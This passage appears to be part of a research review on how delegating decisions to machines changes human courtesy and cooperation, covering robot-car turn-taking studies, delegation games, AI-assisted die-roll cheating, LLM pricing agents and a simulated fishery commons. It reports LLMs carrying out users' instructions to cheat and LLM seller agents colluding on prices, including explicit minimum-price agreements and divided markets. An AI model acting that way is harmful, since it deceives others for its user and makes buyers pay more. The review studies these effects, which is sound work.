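Most of the pairs described so far had the same equipment for all ten rounds. In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs drove manually for five rounds and then got automatic steering, while another 15 began with automatic steering and then lost it. All 30 pairs could send messages. Drivers quickly began yielding less when automatic steering came on. When it went off, yielding didn't measurably recover, and drivers didn't slow down or send more messages.

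A machine can therefore leave people less courteous after it is removed, at least for a few minutes. However, five rounds is a short time to recover. Helbing and colleagues' representative pair took far longer to settle into alternation, even without a machine. The pairs who lost their automatic steering had also never taken turns with each other, so this experiment didn't test whether two people with a settled habit of alternating would return to it after a period of automation.

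### Support or replacement

Shirado and colleagues think the crucial difference is whether a machine supports a person's decision or replaces it. Automatic braking gave drivers more time, but they still had to work out who would go first. Automatic steering settled that for them, so the other driver became more like an obstacle than someone with whom they had to solve a problem.

The two systems also changed the payoffs, which might explain the results without reference to human agency. The cars with both systems help separate these explanations. Their automatic swerve took longer than yielding by hand, so a pair could earn most by taking turns. Without messages, these drivers behaved much like those with braking alone. But with messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 32.0% for drivers with braking alone.

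This result favours the researchers' explanation, but doesn't rule out that the payoffs also mattered. If both drivers in these cars refused to yield, they lost some time, whereas manual drivers lost the whole bonus. The drivers in these cars therefore had less to gain by sorting out whose turn it was, and they used messages only 17.7% of the time. Manual steering may also take mental effort that the payments don't account for. Shirado and colleagues raise this possibility, but point out that drivers in the combined condition often steered by hand anyway.

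An AI assistant could be on either side of this distinction. It could tell its user "A table is free, but three parties are on the waitlist" and let the user decide whether to take it, or it could make the decision itself by booking the table the moment it appears, in which case the user may never learn that anyone was waiting. The experiment gives some reason to expect more courtesy from people with the first kind of assistant, although it involved toy cars, which are very different from restaurant bookings.

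### Real and virtual cars

People might also be less considerate when they meet only on a screen. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared the robot cars with virtual copies on a virtual road. The 240 participants, in 120 pairs, were divided equally between real and virtual cars, with or without automatic steering and with or without messages. They knew whether their cars were real.

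| | Collisions, no messages | Collisions, messages | Turn-taking, no messages | Turn-taking, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual cars | 18.7% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 17.3% |
| Real cars | 11.3% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 24.7% |

Drivers of real cars crashed less often than drivers of virtual cars, but they took turns more often only if they could send messages. Without messages they took turns less often, apparently because they waited longer before swerving. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any condition, and the share of drivers who swerved before the warning fell from 37.9% to 6.6%. Automatic steering again raised earnings. Among pairs with virtual cars and no messages, it added about $1.23 over ten rounds to the roughly $5.12 they earned without it.

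The participants' comments fit these figures. Manual drivers often wrote "we". One wrote, "I tried to be courteous and let the other driver go ahead," and described how the two ended up taking turns. A driver with automatic steering had gone as fast as possible and "wasn't really concerned about the other driver".

The 2025 study may share some sessions with the 2023 study, since its figures for real cars are almost the same and it cites a preregistration from 2022. It therefore isn't clearly an independent replication. Its new evidence comes from virtual cars, and shows that turn-taking can develop between strangers on a screen and that automatic steering prevents it there too.

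### Programming a vehicle in advance

Other researchers have found that people become more cooperative when a machine acts for them. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), participants imagined travelling in a car that had come to a stop and chose whether to turn on the air conditioning. Turning it on made them more comfortable but used energy, which was bad for everyone. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

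The first experiment had 96 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* Each played ten rounds with three other people, without communicating. Half decided at each stop whether to turn on the air conditioning, and the other half programmed their vehicle's choices beforehand. Those who programmed their vehicle left the air conditioning off significantly more often. The difference didn't depend on how selfish or selfless people had rated themselves.

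De Melo and colleagues propose that programming a machine ahead of time makes the immediate reward less prominent. Someone sitting in a hot car wants cool air now, while someone writing instructions for a future journey can more easily consider what everyone would be better off doing. *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) reports four more experiments that tested this idea and its limits, bringing the total to 1,225 participants.

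Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* summarises the findings. The second experiment supported the proposed explanation. In the third, people could reprogram their vehicles during the game, and those who programmed still cooperated more. In the fourth, participants adjusted their programs to how the others had behaved. The same effect appeared in the fifth, which used an abstract game without vehicles.

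The effect persisted in the third experiment, where people were free to change the program, which suggests that they didn't cooperate only because they couldn't back out. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a later study, also found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance than among those who interacted directly.

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) studied how fairly people behave through agents in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), participants treated others more fairly through a machine than directly, but they were just as fair without one when they had to state in advance what they would do in each possible situation. This suggests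 that planning ahead, rather than the machine, made the difference. Someone who tells an assistant "Get me a table for tonight" hasn't done that kind of planning.

### Contributing through an agent

Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran an experiment on delegation with groups of six. Each participant began with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose everything. A fair share was 2 units per round, but anyone who gave less could keep more, as long as the others made up the difference.

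Some participants played for themselves, while others picked one of five agents at the start to play for them. Three of the agents gave a fixed amount every time (nothing, 2 units or 4 units). The fourth contributed when the rest of the group had given little in the previous round, and the fifth when they had given enough. The list identified the agents only by letters and didn't describe any of them as fair or selfish. Other participants customised an agent by choosing its first contribution and how it would respond to the rest of the group.

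| | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People playing directly | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents chosen from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Customised agents | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Each agent served a different person, so this setup is closer to a world of user-loyal agents than the driving experiments are. Among people who customised their agents, only 8.3% chose one that never contributed, and about 41% chose one that would step in when the others gave too little.

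Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices. An agent sticks to its plan, so a participant who feels betrayed in the fourth round can't hold back in the fifth. This differs from the explanation of de Melo and colleagues, whose participants cooperated more even when they could change the program. Both explanations could be true, since a group trying to reach a target has more to lose when one member changes their mind.

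The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Eight of the 12 groups who played directly succeeded, as did 20 of the 23 groups who used agents. With so few groups, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Payoffs were also more unequal among people who used agents. The experiment had no established courtesy norm for the agents to preserve or weaken.

The agents in the mixed groups came from successful groups in the customised condition, and they contributed at least as much as the people did. Yet in the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought that people had contributed more than the agents. That figure comes from only 15 players, but the belief matters if, as Bicchieri argues, people follow a norm only while they believe that others do. Agents that follow a norm might still weaken it because people assume they aren't following it.

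### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten private die rolls. Each roll paid 1 to 6 cents, depending on the number reported, so participants could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

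| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The first version had 597 participants, who all used the method the researchers assigned. The second had 801, and those with access to a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

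Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by how plainly a person has to ask for the lie. To cheat by writing rules, someone must tell the machine to report a 6 when the die shows a 1. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the misreporting to the machine and avoid the discomfort of asking for it. This is probably the most important finding for everyday assistants, because users usually give them goals rather than rules. Few people would write "Hold tables at five restaurants and cancel four at the last minute", but many might write "Make sure we have somewhere good to eat."

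In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for an LLM. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that people asked it of machines more often. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents told to do the same often refused and reported honestly, even though refusing cost them money.

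A fourth study replaced the dice with a tax, which went to the Red Cross, on money that participants had earned. On average, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the LLMs carried out about 60% in the tax task and about 95% in the dice task. Adding an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance most.

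All four models are now old, and these rates may not hold for current ones. The comparison with human agents still shows that delegating to a compliant machine can remove a check on bad behaviour, since a person asked to do something shabby for someone else may refuse or do it half-heartedly. Users may also prefer agents without that check. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by its past reports, the participants favoured dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

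The results from Köbis and colleagues bear on courtesy only if people treat pushing ahead of others through an agent much as they treat lying through one. Lying about dice isn't a breach of courtesy, and nobody in the game was waiting behind the participant. Köbis and colleagues say that their tasks have no social component.

### Why the results differ

Deciding in advance seems to help in the air-conditioning game, but it can't be enough by itself, because people who wrote rules for the die rolls also decided in advance and were less honest than people who reported each roll. Planning ahead may remove whatever a person would have felt at the time. A passenger in a hot car would have felt tempted to turn on the air conditioning. Someone about to report a false number might have felt a little guilt, and writing a rule meant facing it once instead of ten times.

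Courteous people feel both impatience and embarrassment. A driver in a hurry is tempted not to let anyone in, but might set a more generous rule at home the night before. A customer at a bakery counter is embarrassed to act selfishly in front of the people waiting behind, but wouldn't have to face them if an agent booked online. If this explanation is right, delegation should make people more courteous where impatience is the main obstacle to courtesy, and less courteous where embarrassment is the main restraint on selfishness. None of these experiments compared the two situations directly.

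The experiments also differ in who is harmed by selfish choices. A selfish driver delayed a partner they would face again in the next round, and a selfish contributor risked losing their own money along with everyone else's. False reports of die rolls cost only the researchers money, and the researchers couldn't retaliate. Earlier work on delegation between people fits this pattern. In studies that Fernández Domingos and colleagues review, people who could delegate a decision about sharing money tended to choose agents who gave little, and used them to deflect the blame. When the other party could punish unfairness, outcomes were about as fair with delegation as without it. Some researchers found that people designed negotiating agents that were more selfish than people are when they bargain in person.

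Finally, automatic steering removed the penalty for not yielding, whereas in the common-fund game, a group whose agents contributed too little still had a 90% chance of losing everything. This difference may explain much of why turn-taking vanished in the driving experiments while cooperation held up or improved in the group experiment. De Melo and colleagues' vehicles also left the penalty unchanged, since the air conditioning cost the same whether a person or a program turned it on.

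When Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked people who had used agents about next time, most said they would rather play themselves, though those who had customised their agent were more willing to use one again. In the third and fourth studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% wanted to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. These tasks were short and took little effort, so people may feel differently about an agent that saves them an hour of refreshing a booking page.

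## Pricing algorithms that learn restraint towards competitors

Sellers who use pricing software delegate a decision that comes up repeatedly, usually against the same few rivals, whereas someone who programs a vehicle or picks an agent from a list decides once how the machine will behave. Each pricing algorithm works for its own seller, so research on pricing is also research on machines that act for different principals.

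Restraint here means not undercutting competitors. A petrol station that lowers its price takes customers from the one across the road, and if both keep cutting, both earn less. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. This works like a courtesy between the sellers, but their customers pay higher prices. Sellers aren't expected to spare each other, and competition law is meant to make them compete. Pricing studies can therefore show whether loyal agents hold back towards each other, but not whether agents keep up a courtesy that people already practised.

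### The competitive price and the joint-profit price

Many laboratory studies of pricing algorithms use the same simulated market, in which sellers choose prices and buyers respond. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 each, and 100 potential customers come by in every round. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share who buy from seller 1 is

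s₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

The 1 at the end accounts for people who buy nothing. A seller that lowers its price attracts some of them and takes customers from its rival.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, with each seller out for itself. The joint-profit price is what a single owner of both businesses would charge. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both. If s is the share of customers who buy from each seller,

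competitive price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

joint-profit price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 2s).

A single owner doesn't mind when a customer switches from one product to the other, so the second formula uses the share of both products. The competitive price is $1.47 and the joint-profit price is $1.92.

| Prices | A's profit per round | B's profit per round | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 | 94 |
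| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 | 73 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41 | $20 | 84 |

If the sellers met only once, each would want to undercut the other, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. When B charges $1.92, A's best reply is $1.66, which earns A an extra $7. If B then charges $1.47 forever, A loses $12 in every later round. As with the drivers who take turns, A does better to hold its price if it values the next round at least 7/19 (about 0.37) as much as the present one.

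Buyers pay 31% more at the joint-profit price, and about a fifth of them stop buying. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get from purchases beyond the price they pay, falls by about $39 per round, more than one and a half times what the two sellers gain.

### What Q-learning algorithms learned

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a market of this kind. Q-learning is an older method that learns by trial and error, with no knowledge of language or economics. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every price it might charge after every pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged in the last round. Each entry estimates all the profit that will follow. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the rule for updating an entry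 after each round:

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry for the new situation).

The 0.95 is a discount factor, so profit in the next round counts for 95% as much as profit now. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random, and it does this less often over time.

An algorithm that uses a table like this can learn restraint. Earning $34 in every round is worth $34/0.05, or $680, while earning $22 in every round is worth $440. Suppose the entry for undercutting is 700, so the algorithm undercuts. It makes $41, but the rival also cuts its price, and the best entry in the new situation is only 440. The entry for undercutting then falls to 0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 440), or about 664. This is less than 680, so next time the algorithm holds its price, without any model of why the rival reacted.

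Calvano and colleagues found that their algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. When one undercut the other, a limited period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually returned to a high level. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand, the number of sellers and the amount of uncertainty.

Researchers disagree about why the algorithms keep prices high. The algorithms may have learned to reward restraint and punish undercutting, or they may have stopped experimenting before discovering that undercutting is profitable, in which case their high prices involve no reciprocity. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by observing how the algorithms respond when one of them cuts its price. Calvano and colleagues found that the others punished the cut, which supports the first explanation, at least in the market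 they studied.

Pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices without considering how rivals will respond. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. One exception was UCB against a copy of itself, which ended with prices close to the maximum allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and takes no account of how its price will affect a rival's later behaviour. PPO, which does aim for the highest long-run reward, ended near the competitive price against its own copy. Bichler and colleagues also note later findings that high prices under Q-learning depend on how the algorithms explore, how researchers tune them, and whether both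 sellers use the same kind of algorithm.

Q-learning also seemed unlikely to work this way in a real shop. Following the earlier study, Keppo and colleagues counted training as complete only when the algorithm's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices ten times a day would need 27 years to get through that many rounds.

### Language models as sellers

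Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put LLM agents in the simulated market described above. They first tested five models, each as the only seller, and chose GPT-4 for the main experiment because only it reliably found the most profitable price.

Two GPT-4 agents, each acting for a different firm, set prices for 300 rounds. Each knew its own costs and could see both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. Neither knew the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices, but each could leave itself notes about its plans and what it had learned.

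Fish and colleagues instructed all the agents to make long-run profit their top priority, but varied how the instructions ended. One version told agents not to take "actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged them to experiment and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version suggested matching a rival's price or punishing a price cut.

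Each wording was used in 21 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting wording, the average price over the last 50 rounds was $1.69, and each firm earned about $28.60 per round, roughly halfway between competitive and joint profits. With the profit wording, prices were substantially higher, exceeding $1.92 in some runs, and profits came close to the most the firms could have earned together.

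The agents already knew what the undercutting wording told them. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each wording whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, the agents said yes in all 20 trials. The undercutting wording apparently made them pay more attention to this. A shopkeeper who wrote the profit wording would have no reason to suspect that it would lead to higher prices for customers.

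In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.19, so a much more capable model still kept prices well above the competitive level. The result with GPT-4 also held when demand varied randomly and when the two products differed in quality.

Restraint was less profitable for an agent when its rival didn't share it. When one firm's agent had the profit wording and its rival had the undercutting wording, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the undercutting wording charged less than the other and earned more. The agent with the profit wording set lower prices than it did against a rival with the same wording, but not low enough to catch up. Cars that always yield are in a similar position, because their politeness benefits other drivers.

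Fish and colleagues also had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5% of that value, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often. The agents were buyers here, so their low bids reduced the seller's revenue.

### Why the agents held their prices

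The GPT-4 agents sometimes wrote about price wars in their notes. Of the 239 sentences that used the term, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. These sentences were more common with the profit wording. But a language model's stated reasons can have little to do with its later actions, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices.

The researchers reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 3.9 cents. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 3.8 cents. Deleting the notes can't explain both changes, because it was done in both cases. The effect of price-war concerns seems real but modest compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive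 price and the price that maximizes joint profit.

The agents retaliated less than their notes might suggest. With the profit wording, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous round charged about 1 cent less itself. If the rival stayed 10 cents lower, the agent's response would build up to about 2 cents. By the demand formula, a seller who cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 against such an opponent would still earn about $39 per round, more than the $34 from keeping the higher price. The agents may therefore have held their prices to avoid a price war that was unlikely to happen. However, these estimates come from ordinary price changes within the runs, and a large cut might have provoked a stronger reaction.

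Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit wording again led to higher prices, above the competitive level in 76% of runs, compared with 29% for the undercutting wording. But agents responded more strongly to a rival's price with the undercutting wording, the reverse of what Fish and colleagues had found. This suggests that retaliation was not the main thing keeping prices up, since the agents that retaliated more had lower prices.

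### Matched prices and divided markets

Agents can also coordinate in larger groups. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs each aimed to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

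Even without direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion and suggests that competition can disappear because similar agents tend to act alike. Matching prices don't prove collusion, since fierce competition also pushes sellers with equal costs towards the same price. Anthropic doesn't give the price levels, which would show how much buyers lost. The agreements in the private channel are clearer evidence of collusion, because the agents stated what they were doing.

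Sellers can also show restraint by leaving a whole market to a rival. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two agents decided how much of two products to make over 50 rounds. Each agent could make one product for $40 and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each agent. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each agent ended up with one product to itself. Neither agent returned to a market it had left, although returning would have brought a quick profit.

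Dividing the markets this way is partly efficient, since each firm made what it could make more cheaply. But GPT-4.1 agents also divided the markets when costs differed by only $1, and in the representative run buyers got about 27% less benefit than they would have under competition. Other models often divided the markets too, though only a few reduced output enough to hurt buyers.

### What weakens restraint

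Keppo and colleagues tested how well high prices survive when sellers differ. Their theory starts from the same trade-off between a quick gain and later losses, but adds the chance ρ that the rival detects a cut. With a gain of $7 and a loss of $12 per round, restraint is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least

7 / (7 + 12ρ).

This is a little under 0.4 if the rival always notices a price cut, and 0.7 if it notices only one cut in four. A seller therefore has more reason to hold back when its rival can see what it does.

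They then ran LLM agents based on a version of DeepSeek-R1 in the simulated market, ten times for each pairing. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents to count only the current round.

| Pair of sellers | Average price above $1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees the rival's past prices | 7% |
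| Patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |

The results for patience and information fit the theory. In one run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at $1.60 and didn't respond when the rival tried to raise prices. The better-informed rival responded by settling just below, at $1.55. Agents running models of different sizes still kept prices high, apparently because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

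Fish and colleagues had also told agents to prefer earlier profits, and found almost no change in prices. But their instruction was much milder, since it didn't say how strongly to prefer them. Agents that received it even mentioned price wars more often.

Adding sellers also weakened restraint. Keppo and colleagues compared all prices with the competitive price for two sellers, and found them 36% higher with three sellers, 11% higher with four and 3% higher with five. These figures overstate how much restraint weakened, because the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. The last two columns below apply the demand formula to each number of sellers.

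| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 |

Three sellers reached exactly the price a single owner would have chosen. Five never settled on a stable price within 1,000 rounds, but still charged about 15% more than the competitive price.

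Keppo and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini five times in each condition, and its agents showed so much restraint that they priced above the most profitable level. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, well above the joint-profit price. At $2.31 each would earn only about $24 per round, barely more than under competition, so buyers lost a great deal for almost no gain to the sellers. When only one agent was patient, the price fell to $2.00, where each would earn about $33. The difference in patience weakened the agents' restraint but brought them closer to the most profitable price.

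Prices also depend on what information a firm gives the model and how the model sets prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that saw the full history of prices, including their rivals', and chose a new price every round could keep prices high even when the cheapest seller took every customer. Other agents saw only a summary of their own past profits and assigned probabilities to different prices every 25 rounds. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they played against copies of themselves. In some mixed pairs, one agent set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it.

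### Bringing prices down

When Keppo and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, most pairs charged about $1.04, barely above cost. Each seller would earn about $2 per round at that price, compared with $22 under ordinary competition. Few firms would choose such an instruction voluntarily, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could check whether a firm had used it.

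Garra tried three other remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and wording. The first was a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced the profits shown to an agent that had been overcharging, by an amount that depended on the chance of detection and the accumulated overcharge. The third added another seller whose prices varied randomly around $1.47.

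| | Profit wording | Undercutting wording | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

The damages brought prices close to the competitive level although the agents didn't know about the rule, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had worked it out. They found that high prices earned less. Adding a third seller lowered prices the most, but a new competitor takes customers from the others anyway, so it's hard to say how much of the drop came from disrupting their restraint. With so few runs, the ranking of the remedies is tentative.

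### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in signs of algorithmic pricing at each station. Most came around the time the software was widely introduced.

A station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its profits, such as a new manager, so comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A brand-wide decision makes each of the brand's stations more likely to use the software, but is unlikely to depend on local conditions at any one of them.

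In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors found that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage, since most of it is cost.

This pattern fits the idea that the algorithms held back from competing with each other. It is hard to explain if the software was merely better at finding profitable prices, because a station should then have benefited even when its rival didn't use it. A later version of the study, which Harrington (2024) quotes, extends the finding to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

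However, the stations may not have had fully separate agents. Harrington points out that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, discuss in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) the possibility that a supplier acts as a hub, with the firms using its software as spokes. Two stations with the same supplier might be more like two clients of one adviser than like rivals whose agents have learned restraint. The margins alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

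### Rivals and everyone else

The pricing studies support a limited conclusion about courtesy: agents that serve competing principals can sustain reciprocity if they meet repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can retaliate. They don't need to care about each other, or even be told to cooperate.

Agents for two neighbours who share a car charger could meet these conditions and might learn to alternate. Agents for strangers who want the same restaurant table usually wouldn't meet them. They are in a worse position than the seller in Keppo and colleagues' experiment that couldn't see its rival's prices, because that seller faced the same rival in the next round.

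When sellers in these markets charged the same high price, buyers couldn't punish one by switching to another, so they had to pay or go without. The agents held back towards rivals who could hurt their profits and charged more to customers who couldn't, as a profit-maximising agent has reason to do. Courtesy, by contrast, often extends to strangers who can't return it. If the neighbours' agents learned to share the charger, they might divide all the good hours between them and leave none for a visitor without an agent.

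## Language-model agents sharing a commons

Restraint in a commons benefits the whole group, because everyone in it depends on the shared resource. Sellers who keep their prices high together, by contrast, pass the cost on to buyers. Researchers can measure restraint in a commons by how long the resource lasts. Many experiments with LLM agents use the same imaginary lake as the resource.

### The fishery

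*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the lake as part of GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents fish in the lake, which holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A run lasts up to 12 months. Each agent's instructions include the rules and the goal of maximising its own long-term income, but no encouragement to be greedy or generous.

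The agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If they take 60 tons a month, the 40 tons left after the first month grow to 80, the 20 left after the second grow to 40, and the lake runs out in the third. Even if only one agent takes 12 tons a month and the others keep to 10, the lake runs out in the fifth month.

Whether a selfish agent should hold back depends on what the others do. Each ton caught beyond the first 50 removes two tons from the next month's stock. If the five agents would have shared those two tons equally, the one that took the extra ton gains 1 ton and loses only 0.4. But if the other four each take 10 tons a month for as long as the lake lasts, an agent that does the same catches 120 tons over the year, compared with 60 if it empties the lake in the first month. An agent that knew which month was the last could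 catch 170 tons by waiting until then to empty the lake.

A group can therefore exhaust the lake because its agents fail to foresee what their catches will do, or because they foresee it and are unwilling to hold back. Agents loyal to one user could overcome the first problem by becoming more capable, but that wouldn't give them a reason to care about other users.

### Failing to foresee depletion

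Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two other scenarios with the same arithmetic: a shared pasture and a river polluted by factories. Most groups exhausted the resource within a month or two. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. These models are now old, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

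To look for the cause, the researchers also gave each model short problems about the lake, such as working out how much everyone could safely take. Models that solved more of these problems kept the resource going longer. When a model had to choose a catch without group discussion, it chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

Piatti and colleagues report that the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't discuss it. In most conversations, agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. They rarely punished anyone for taking too much, and an agent that had overfished usually avoided the subject.

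Groups also lasted four months longer on average when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This hint used what moral philosophers call universalization, judging an action by asking, "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also stated the safe amount, so the improvement could have come from the moral idea or simply from the number.

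A later replication suggests that the number mattered. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setting.

| Model | Months without hint | Months with hint | Tons per agent without hint | Tons per agent with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 74 |
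| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119 | 120 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120 | 120 |

Even without the hint, GPT-4o agents sustained the lake's fish stock, but they caught far less than they could have. With the hint, they caught more. A purely moral appeal to restraint would probably not have increased their catch, whereas knowing the limit could help both reckless and overcautious agents.

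Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. In groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut its catch once the others objected, and all of these groups lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three survived. The GPT-4o-mini agents still reduced their catches after the discussion, but by then they had taken too much.

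In another version, the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it made the place unlivable. The arithmetic was equivalent to the fishery's, yet nearly every model succeeded, and agents sometimes discussed a rota, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the human habit of rotating household chores. If so, agents may be more likely to take turns in situations that resemble ones where people usually do.

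### Newer models

Newer models don't always preserve the lake either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each. Every agent needed 7 tons a month to stay in the game, so a group of five agents needed 35 tons. The lake could supply 50, but only 21 of the 40 groups completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

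When agents could also write and vote on laws, 30 of the 40 groups succeeded. This difference could be due to chance, given that Rehm made six comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could barely feed five agents, only 2 of 40 groups succeeded, with or without laws. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the earlier agents couldn't starve.

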